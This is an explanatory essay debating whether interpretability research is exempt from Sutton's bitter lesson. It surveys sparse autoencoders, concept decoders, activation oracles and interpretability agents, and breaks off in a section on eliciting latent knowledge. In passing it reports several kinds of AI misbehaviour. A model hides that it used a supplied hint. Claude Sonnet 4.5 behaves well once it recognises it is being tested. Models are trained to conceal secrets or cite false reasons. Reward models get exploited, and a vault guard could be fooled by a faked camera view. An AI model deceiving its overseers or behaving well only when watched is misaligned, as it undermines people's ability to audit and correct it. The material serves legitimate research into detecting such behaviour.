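# Does the need for human-understandable explanations exempt interpretability from the bitter lesson?

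## The bitter lesson and the argument that interpretability escapes it

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that use growing amounts of computation have ended up beating methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), named it in a short essay in March 2019. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the learned systems behind chatbots and most other modern AI.

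The bitter lesson might not hold for interpretability, because an explanation of a chess program has to make sense to somebody, while the program itself only has to win. One can argue from this difference that interpretability will always need concepts from people, however cheap computation becomes. This is the exemption argument.

### Sutton's essay

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that most researchers have worked as if the computing power available to them were fixed, even though the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. If computing power were fixed, adding human knowledge of the domain would be one of the only ways to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better. Sutton grants that using human knowledge need not conflict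 with using more computation, but says that in practice it does, because researchers have limited time and grow attached to one approach, and because hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

Four observations about the history of the field carry the argument:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
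3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite direction, by scaling up search and learning.

Search means trying many possibilities, such as sequences of moves in a game, and learning means adjusting a system from data or experience. Sutton singles them out because both seem able to use any amount of computation.

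In the first example, chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been using methods based on human understanding of the game, and they complained that people didn't play by brute force. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but their work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale, along with a value function (an estimate of how good a position is) that the program learned by playing against itself.

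In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptors of image patches. Modern networks have dropped all of these and, by Sutton's account, keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

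Convolution, the last example, applies the same small filter across a whole image. It builds in a human idea about pictures, that an object stays the same object when it moves. So the lesson allows some built-in structure, provided it is general and does not stop a system from using more computation. Language models are an even less clear case because they learn from human writing, and Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton's remark that they put in "lots of human knowledge".

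Sutton's second general point bears more directly on interpretability. He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, symmetries or multiple agents, and build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. This is advice about what to put into a system rather than what can be described in it afterwards. But it is still a difficulty for anyone who hopes to describe a trained network briefly, because if its contents are endlessly complex, any description a person can hold in mind will leave most of them out.

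All of Sutton's examples also had a measure of success. Chess and Go have winners, a speech recogniser has an error rate, and an image classifier is right or wrong, so people could tell which system was best without understanding how it worked. The exemption argument starts from the fact that interpretability has no such measure.

### What interpretability researchers study

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries for every word or piece of a word, and the entries are unlabeled. The designers choose how the network learns but not what it learns.

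A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as a passage being in French or mentioning the colour red. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, sets a fairly strict test for features. A feature must be a geometric structure in the space of possible activations, often a direction. Its strength must predict the presence of the concept, and turning it up or down must cause a corresponding change in the model's behaviour. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a computation.

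The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers choose a property in advance, such as whether a word is a noun, and train a small classifier to predict it from the network's activations. Probes are useful and take little compute, but they have two drawbacks. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe finds only concepts that somebody has already thought to look for.

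Other work proceeds by hand. In a well-known case from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo a prime p, which is the arithmetic of a clock face with p hours. The network had not learned anything like column addition. It turned each number into an angle and represented it by the sine and cosine of that angle, at a handful of frequencies w = 2πk/p. It then combined these using the identity

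cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and gave each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies. The score is highest when c equals a + b modulo p. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, had found this algorithm with no help from anyone. To recognise it, the researchers needed to know about Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves.

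Results like this can be beautiful, but they are slow to produce and less final than they look. Barez and colleagues give the example of tiny networks trained on group operations, a precise mathematical task that generalises the earlier one. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

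Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, hand much of the work to a learning algorithm. An SAE is a second model that rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each φ is a direction that the SAE has learned and nearly all the weights α are zero for any given input. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activation accurately while using few entries. Nobody tells it which features to find. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, far more than any team could have compiled by inspection. The words come afterwards, when a person, or more often another language model, looks at the inputs that activate an entry and writes a label for it.

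Researchers took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. The most famous example of the problem is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads the features across shared neurons. This is called superposition, and it means researchers have to separate the features before studying them.

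Cammarata challenges this reasoning in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence. The essay attributes the tangle in InceptionV1, the image model used in much early work, to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. It reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret when the architecture is given ordinary improvements and the model's size and training data stay the same. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), extends the argument to language models, reporting that their neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

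The sparsity half of that claim holds up less well across models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is legible, a person might be unable to follow all the ones that matter for a single token. If Cammarata is right, SAEs may have been unnecessary, but a person or a program still has to describe what each neuron does in terms a reader can use.

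### Building better AI is a separate question

People who bring up the bitter lesson against interpretability often mean that studying networks does not help anyone build better ones, which is not what the exemption argument is about. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) sets out the objection that scaled-up simple systems beat customised systems that embody human knowledge. Because improvements from interpretability are customised in this way, the objection goes, they will lose in the end.

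Potts, who works at Stanford, denies that the improvements have to be customised, and gives the example of positional encodings. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needs a signal for each word's position in the text. Early versions gave each absolute position its own code. Researchers studied what transformers did with these codes, saw their limits, and devised schemes that scaled better and helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts argues that scaling up the old encodings would not have been enough. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus also found a better image classifier by using a new method to trace an existing one's decisions. The discovery of induction heads, attention components that together continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to improvements in a rival architecture.

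This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but it depends on a wide definition of interpretability. Potts calls the work on positional encodings interpretability "in a broad sense", and also counts informal analysis that draws on intuition and trial experiments. A critic could accept the history and still doubt that circuits or SAEs have contributed much. Potts largely agrees with such a critic about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt, as far as is publicly known without finding a circuit.

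Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) goes further and argues for making interpretability part of training. For example, a model trained on basic mathematics written in the voice of a pirate will get better at mathematics but will also learn to talk like a pirate. Goodfire measures how far the update from this text points along each SAE feature, weighted by how active the feature is, to produce a labelled list of what the model would learn. The list includes pirate speech and stray items such as encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So". If a user complains about the pirate speech, the model could then be trained to learn the mathematics without it. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the model ends up expressing them in another way, but Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem.

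Goodfire places this programme on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson". That seems a fair description of the design, since nobody writes the network by hand or hard-wires human rules into it, and the extra computation goes into backpropagation, the general procedure by which networks learn. The benefit at scale is less certain. Goodfire expects a dramatically better return on computation, but this is a forecast from a company with a stake in it, and Goodfire itself says current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

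Even if Potts and Goodfire are both right, general methods might still replace interpretability's own methods, as they replaced hand-built chess knowledge. The better positional encodings would have been just as good if a trained AI system had found the flaw in the old ones. Interpretability might also need human concepts to do its own job even if it contributed nothing to building models. In the pirate example, general optimisation finds the directions, but the method is useful only because one of them has a label that matches what a user would complain about in plain English.

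### The exemption argument, step by step

The argument runs as follows.

1. A result in interpretability counts only if people can understand it.
2. Understanding it requires concepts that people have or can acquire.
3. Spending more computation on a general objective does not select those concepts.
4. So human-supplied concepts remain necessary, and the bitter lesson does not apply.

Step 1 takes a common aim of the field and makes it a condition of success. Barez and colleagues call the field's methods "largely human-centric", since researchers want an understanding that people can reason about, whether it comes as text, a plot or a list of words.

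Step 2 depends heavily on the words "or can acquire". A reader who doesn't know trigonometry couldn't understand the modular addition result, but could learn the trigonometry from a textbook. It is less clear that everything in a network can be learned this way. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and deliberately don't require it to have a natural human description. A network may rely on units that people have no words for, and the survey notes that researchers have barely explored them.

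Most of the empirical dispute is about step 3. SAEs seem to support it. With more computation, an SAE can have a larger dictionary and reconstruct activations more accurately, but its objective doesn't directly measure whether people can understand its features. It uses sparsity as a proxy, which Sharkey and colleagues judge to be a poor one. But many SAE features do make sense to people, often more than single neurons do. The defensible version of step 3 is therefore that a general objective does not *reliably* select human concepts.

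Step 4 could mean that researchers must write the concepts in themselves, as the chess programmers did, or only that human judgement has to enter somewhere, perhaps as examples or grades from which a general method learns. The first three steps support at most the second, weaker reading, which Sutton could probably accept. People made up the rules of chess, and a program can be told what counts as checkmate without violating the bitter lesson.

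Three other positions each reject a different step. Those who think people need not understand the explanations reject step 1, and can cite the observation in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that complex systems do not easily reduce to simple mechanisms. Those who think networks already use human concepts reject step 3, because they believe ordinary training leads networks to many of these concepts. Those who favor training AI systems to do the interpreting reject step 4. Jacob Steinhardt's proposal for *scalable end to end interpretability*, for example, would make usefulness to people part of the training set-up and leave computation to find the concepts.

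## The case for training AI systems to do the interpreting

Interpretability has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess, but researchers can score many things closely related to an explanation, and Steinhardt's proposal builds on this. For example, they can test a claim that certain neurons make a model refuse requests by switching those neurons off and counting the refusals. They can also check a prediction of what a model will write next against what it actually writes. Results like these can be used to train an AI system, and they are easy to produce in huge numbers.

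Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the research organisation Transluce, made the proposal in December 2025. It has three steps:

1. Choose a task that a system could do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons that turn a behaviour on or off.
2. Train an AI assistant on that task with a large amount of data.
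3. Make what the assistant has learned extractable by people, either by forcing it through a narrow channel that they can read or by rewarding good explanations during training.

Steinhardt expects the assistant to become superhuman at the narrow job of understanding one model, and to keep improving with more data and computation. Researchers still design the task and the channel, but they don't have to work out by hand what any neuron does. This is why Steinhardt considers the approach the most in line with the bitter lesson.

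*The Sweet Lesson* (Hoogland, 2025) applies Sutton's argument to AI safety as a whole and concludes that solutions to safety problems should improve with more compute. SAEs partly meet this standard because they first learn the features that most reduce reconstruction error. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, hopes for an algorithm that would build an explanation of a model piece by piece within a compute budget, starting with the most important pieces.

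Hoogland adds the condition that the ideal limit of the procedure has to be safe. One reader of the essay pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a learned estimate of what people want. With more optimisation, the estimated score keeps rising, but the true quality eventually falls because the model exploits errors in the estimate. The same condition applies to Steinhardt's assistant. In the limit, a system trained to predict a model's behaviour predicts it perfectly, but it could do so without explaining anything. The case therefore depends heavily on the third step.

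### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi, Steinhardt and colleagues (2025) built a system on this plan in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. An encoder turns the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, into a short list of active concepts. A decoder, itself a language model, receives the list and a plain-English question about what Llama is doing, and writes an answer.

The encoder produces its list without seeing the question, so the list has to help with many different questions. The list is also a bottleneck, because the decoder never receives the activations and can learn about Llama's internal state only through the list.

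The encoder stores 32,768 directions in the space of possible activations, one for each concept. For every token it measures how far the activation a points along each direction, keeps the 16 largest scores and sets the others to zero. It then converts the result into a vector a′ that the decoder can take as input:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b).

W_enc holds the directions, b is a learned offset for each concept, TopK keeps only the largest scores, and W_emb does the conversion. Training sets all of these except the number 16, which the researchers chose.

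In a toy example with invented numbers, an activation has three entries, (2, 1, −2), and the encoder has four concepts, keeps two and uses no offset. The encoder scores each concept by multiplying the activation's entries by the concept's matching entries and adding the products.

| Concept | Direction | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dates | (1, 0, −1) | 4 | yes |
| decimals | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | yes |
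| cooking | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | no |
| French | (0, 0, 1) | −2 | no |

The decoder then receives "dates, 4" and "decimals, 3" as vectors. If someone asks which non-numerical topic the model is processing, the decoder should answer "dates".

Huang and colleagues ran the full-size version of this test. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, which would make sense if it were processing the numbers as dates, since 11 September comes after 9 September. Date-related concepts were among the most active on over 90 percent of such questions, but the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates on only about 30 percent. The list of active concepts was therefore a better guide here than the decoder's answer. Earlier work had found that suppressing Llama's date-related neurons corrects the error, which is good independent evidence that the concepts affect its behaviour.

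The system learns its concepts without human labels. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama processes the first two pieces, and the encoder turns Llama's activations on the second into concepts. The decoder then predicts each token of the third piece from those concepts and the tokens before it in that piece. Because the encoder and decoder train together, the encoder learns to select concepts that help the decoder predict.

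The target at this stage is the real continuation of the web page, not what Llama would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, which is closer to the stated aim of predicting the model's behaviour, but this worked slightly less well.

Training also needed a manual fix. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any list. The researchers added a term to the objective that nudges unused concepts towards current activations. This kept over 90 percent of concepts in use.

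In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions. It trains on conversations in which Llama has assumed something about the user, such as their job or marital status. Huang and colleagues trained on 78 such attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well as a similar decoder that received the full activations. A version built on a ready-made SAE did poorly, which suggests that the encoder and decoder need to learn together.

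The researchers then tried the system on behaviour that Llama does not report reliably:

- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50 percent of the time, while the other methods, including asking Llama itself, stayed below 30 percent.
- **Secret hints.** Llama received questions such as "What is the 9,950th prime?" together with a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When asked afterwards, it tended to credit a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint far more often, though it did best with the bottleneck removed.
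- **Refusals.** Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request. Asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder named legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility.

The evidence on refusals is the weakest of these. The concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could easily be active on harmless prompts. Even if Llama represents legal risk when it refuses, that may not be why it refuses, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to test directly.

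### LatentQA and activation oracles

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the idea of asking a language model about activations. They observed that most interpretability methods produce circuits, vectors or single numbers, which people cannot read directly. So they trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, much as other researchers train models to answer questions about pictures.

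The difficulty is knowing the right answers, which LatentQA gets by controlling the input. The researchers instruct a model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and collect its activations during a conversation. Because they wrote the instruction, they can grade answers to questions about the assistant's tone.

An activation oracle is a decoder of this kind, trained more broadly so that it can answer almost any question about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) combined three kinds of training data. They kept the LatentQA questions and added seven existing classification tasks, rewritten as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" For the third kind, the oracle receives the activations from a stretch of text and has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after that text. Any text can supply these examples,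 which made up about 600,000 of the million training examples. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The hardest tests used models trained to conceal information. For example, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the prompt, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a model altered in this way. It still identified the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best available method of any kind. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the same work, adds that the oracles improve "simply by scaling training data quantity and diversity".

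But all the training answers come from existing text: an instruction, a label or the neighbouring words. No example contains the true reason a model changed its answer halfway through a calculation, because nobody knows it. To answer questions like that, the oracle has to generalise from easier ones.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes the promise of the method as "interpretability via the bitter lesson" but reports that it fell short on realistic tasks. Nearly half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. One answer, about a model working on a mathematics problem, was that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". Specific answers were often wrong. For example, the oracle mentioned eggs laid by hens when asked what a model was considering during a puzzle about melting ice cubes.

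Even a correct answer may not reflect anything in the model's internal state beyond the text it has processed. An oracle that has learned to recover nearby words from activations can reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion, and one of their tests rules it out. They gave a model logic puzzles, each in a complete version and a version missing a necessary fact, and inserted the same neutral words into its reasoning on both. The oracle received only the activations from those words. If it had been detecting the model's confusion, its answers should have differed between the two versions, but they agreed in 53 of 54 cases. It also never identified the missing fact. The activations may not have carried that information, but the oracle still reported something missing in more than half of the complete puzzles.

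Better training data fixes some of this. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that many LatentQA questions ask for details that the activations probably do not contain, which teaches the oracle to guess. They had another language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on it. Switching to these questions raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Further changes, such as supplying activations from several layers at once, raised it to 0.435.

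The improved oracle still hallucinates often. On the secret-word task, its single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but only about a fifth of the cases remained.

These results offer evidence both for and against applying the bitter lesson to interpretability. The largest single gain came from people thinking carefully about what an activation could contain, which looks like the kind of domain knowledge that Sutton warns about. But that knowledge went into a recipe that a language model can follow millions of times, and no one had to say what the activations meant. Bauer and colleagues expect the biggest future gains to come from a better task that needs no labels. Their favoured candidate is the natural language autoencoder, which learns to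 describe an activation in text so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

### Where human readability comes in

Steinhardt and the others can accept step 3 of the exemption argument, that a general objective does not reliably select human concepts, because they build readability into the set-up. A Predictive Concept Decoder can pass on only 16 concepts per token, and an activation oracle has to answer in English. Training could also reward answers that help people perform some task. In each case, people specify the form of the explanation and the system learns the content.

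Steinhardt thinks sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they undo superposition and recover the network's true units. If so, a more structured format might be even better. For example, an encoder could output logical formulas, which, unlike a plain list of features, can express how concepts relate.

Huang and colleagues support this case with a thought experiment in which the decoder is a person. Because the encoder learns whatever concepts help its decoder, those concepts would be readable to people by design. In the real system the decoder is a language model, which they call a very rough proxy for a human.

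One of their own examples shows how rough the proxy can be. Llama received a system message implying that the user was male, then a question about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts on the list had labels referring to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A language model can infer "male" from these labels, and so can a person already wondering about the user's gender. But someone reading the list to find out what Llama assumed about the user might well miss it.

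Readability can also reduce accuracy. On one type of jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder identified the harmful action, even though it had never trained without one. If less readable systems predict better, training only for prediction will favour them, and people will have to insist on the bottleneck. The loss in accuracy does seem to shrink with training. On a test where the researchers planted a concept in Llama's activations, the version limited to 16 concepts eventually did as well as the version with no limit.

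But more training may not make the concepts much clearer. Huang and colleagues scored each concept by how well another model could predict, from the concept's label alone, where it would be active. The scores rose with more data but began to level off past 100 million tokens. By then, SAEs that could use 50 features per token had overtaken the new system, and they conclude that standard SAEs may still give the best dictionary of concepts. Specifying the form of an explanation is therefore enough to make it inspectable, but it has not yet produced better human concepts than SAEs, which are not trained to answer questions.

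### Agents that do the old analysis in bulk

Another way to apply computation to interpretability is to keep the existing methods and automate the researchers' work. This can be done with an agent, a language model that runs experiments and uses the results to choose its next step. The agent can use the same tools as a person who analyses circuits by hand, and it can work on many components at once. Improving the underlying language model should also improve the agent.

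Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it circuits that human researchers had already located and explained, and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent could see which earlier words a component attended to, translate intermediate activations into likely next words, and replace a component's output with the one it produced on a different prompt to see what changed. For each component, it formed several hypotheses, tested them and revised them.

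The agent made 6,382 tool calls across six published circuit analyses, and its explanations came fairly close to the human ones. But a much simpler system did about as well by giving the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and asking for an explanation in one pass. Letting the agent choose its own experiments took more computation and brought no consistent gain.

This could mean that more investigation doesn't help, but an improvement would have been hard to detect with this test. It scored the agent by its agreement with the human explanations, and some of those were doubtful. For example, the original researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages, the component attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time, so an agent that reported this correctly would lose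 marks. The language model also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published results, which would let it score well without doing any research.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided both problems by using 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. Each program supplies the correct explanation of its network, and the agent is unlikely to have read about it. Language models assigned up to 79 percent of components to the right general role and correctly described the overall task for up to 83 percent of the networks. Their detailed descriptions of the components were worse, with a top average score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but made mistakes when testing them, writing incomplete plans or code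 that failed to run.

Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on an arithmetic circuit in an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B, where it correctly explained 8 of 10 components. That is encouraging, though in this case the agent might have known the published analysis. Newer language models have since surpassed those used in both studies, and better models tend to make fewer errors in planning and coding.

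If agents like these succeed, it is not obvious which side of Sutton's argument they support. A general system trained with enormous amounts of data and computation does the work, but human researchers supply the tools, the division of the network into components and the idea of what an explanation looks like. This is somewhat like giving the old chess programmers thousands of assistants to write rules about pawn structure. Their program would have far more rules, but one that learned from its own games might still beat it.

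The comparison no longer holds if agents start to invent their own methods. Khan and colleagues already let their agent write new code as well as use the supplied tools, and they withhold the list of possible roles until it has formed and tested its hypotheses. An agent that found a better way to divide up a network, and showed by experiment that it was better, would be discovering content for itself, as Sutton recommends. Until then, agents are mostly evidence that computation can speed up hand-built interpretability. Relatedly, Huang and colleagues prefer direct training because an off-the-shelf language model has never specialised in reading activations.

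### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Steinhardt was responding to a dispute that had divided the field that month. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's interpretability team had dropped reverse-engineering whole networks as its main goal. The team is led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier reverse-engineered the modular addition network. It now picks a concrete safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

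The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests had dropped to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 percent. SAEs did no better, even after years of work on them.

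Google DeepMind also regrets how it measured its work on SAEs. For much of 2024, the team tracked how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations and how few features they used. These numbers improved, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more when it tried to use SAEs for something. It found that they were good at turning up unexpected features but disappointing when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

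In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also help people predict whether it will work on future systems very different from today's.

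Gao thinks progress towards this goal is measurable. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make those stricter. In 2022 a well-known circuit for one simple language behaviour needed over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but the comparison is not quite fair because the team trained its models from scratch to be easier to interpret.

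A commenter on Gao's essay objected that full human understanding is unattainable, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Answering one question at a time does not solve the problem, because a person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. This is close to Sutton's point about the complexity of minds.

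Steinhardt tries to draw on both the pragmatic and the ambitious approaches to interpretability. The argument is that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks combine simple parts into complex ones, while the ambitious programme is indirect and may be impossible. In this account, a trained assistant would have an incentive to understand the whole network and would give people checkable answers to the particular questions they care about. The assistant would hold the complete understanding, so no person would need to.

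Training a second network to do the interpreting deals with the limits of human memory, but the second network has hidden structure of its own. Karvonen and colleagues call their own method "black-box interpretability" because an oracle gives answers without showing how it reached them. A Predictive Concept Decoder is easier to check because its answers depend on a list that people can read, although they can't tell from the list what the encoder left out.

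The three programmes also disagree less about computation than the debate might suggest. Gao wants to design good measures of interpretability and then optimise for them, which a learning algorithm could do as well as a person. Google DeepMind's measurable tasks could also serve as training objectives for an assistant. The pragmatic method relies most on people, who have to suspect that a model recognises tests before they can write the pair of prompts used to find the direction.

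## The case that compute cannot supply human concepts

Training an AI system to interpret a network requires an objective that rewards good explanations. The best argument for the exemption is that nobody can write a satisfactory objective. There may be no way to score an explanation except by its audience's response. Even if there is, an honest interpreter and one that repeats what people already believe may score equally well on the examples people can grade. People may also have no words for some of the network's concepts.

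### The missing score

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that responds to pictures of borzois, a breed of long-nosed Russian hound, and labels it "borzoi detector". Barez and colleagues use this label as an example of a possibly subjective choice. Experiments can show that the feature is active on borzois and that the network stops naming the breed when the feature is off. But the choice between "borzoi detector" and a longer account of the muzzle, ears and coat that the feature combines depends on what the reader wants to know, so experiments can't settle it. Chess programs are easier to compare because they can play each other. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of networks have an objective ground truth.

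Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, ran into this problem when they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The training objective of such an SAE is roughly

‖h − (α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …).

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activation h, and the second is a penalty for using many dictionary entries. λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter description. More computation lowers the total, and the researchers could study how quickly. But they had no principled way to choose λ or to tell afterwards whether they had chosen well. They also tried another form of the penalty, which improved their metrics but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify.

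That result is small but direct evidence for step 3 of the exemption argument, that a general objective does not reliably select human concepts. The researchers noticed the problem only because they looked at the features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly describes the whole field as still reliant on "human-judged empirics".

Some standards for interpretability methods need no human judge. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power. SAEs fail on reproducibility and probes pass, while both get a "maybe" on the other two. None of the four families meets all three standards, but that is a failure of the methods and doesn't mean they can't be scored.

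In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test of interpretability tools with an exact score. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten listed facts, using hidden rules. A rule might depend on whether oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Some models also learned to explain their rule accurately, some learned to cite facts that played no part in it, and the rest learned only to decide. For each model, GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then wrote its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 new cases, and the score was how often its answers matched the model's.

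When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they did not, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing brought no reliable benefit. Because the researchers could score the tools, they could also automate the search for better ones. An automated loop ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours but found only modest improvements.

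So the claim that interpretability has no score is too strong. But the readers in this test were language models, and a tool whose output people couldn't understand would have done just as well if GPT-5.1 could use it. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information its output adds about the model's decision, beyond the ten examples and the model's own explanation. I does not depend on whether people can understand the output.

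No separate score measures whether an explanation uses concepts that people can grasp. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) list ten things that researchers want from an interpretation. The first, which they call uncontested, is that it be in human-understandable terms. They test faithfulness, another item on the list, by intervening on a network that reads handwritten digits. Reversing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit changed the network's answer every time for nine of the ten digits. That test did not require anyone to understand the interpretation, but a test of understandability needs a person, or a model that stands in for one.

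### Two reporters in the diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why asking people to grade the explanations might fail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system evaluates many plans this way and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera.

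If the predictor correctly predicts what the camera will show after such a theft, it must somehow represent the fact that the picture is there. The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, as a learned interpreter that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

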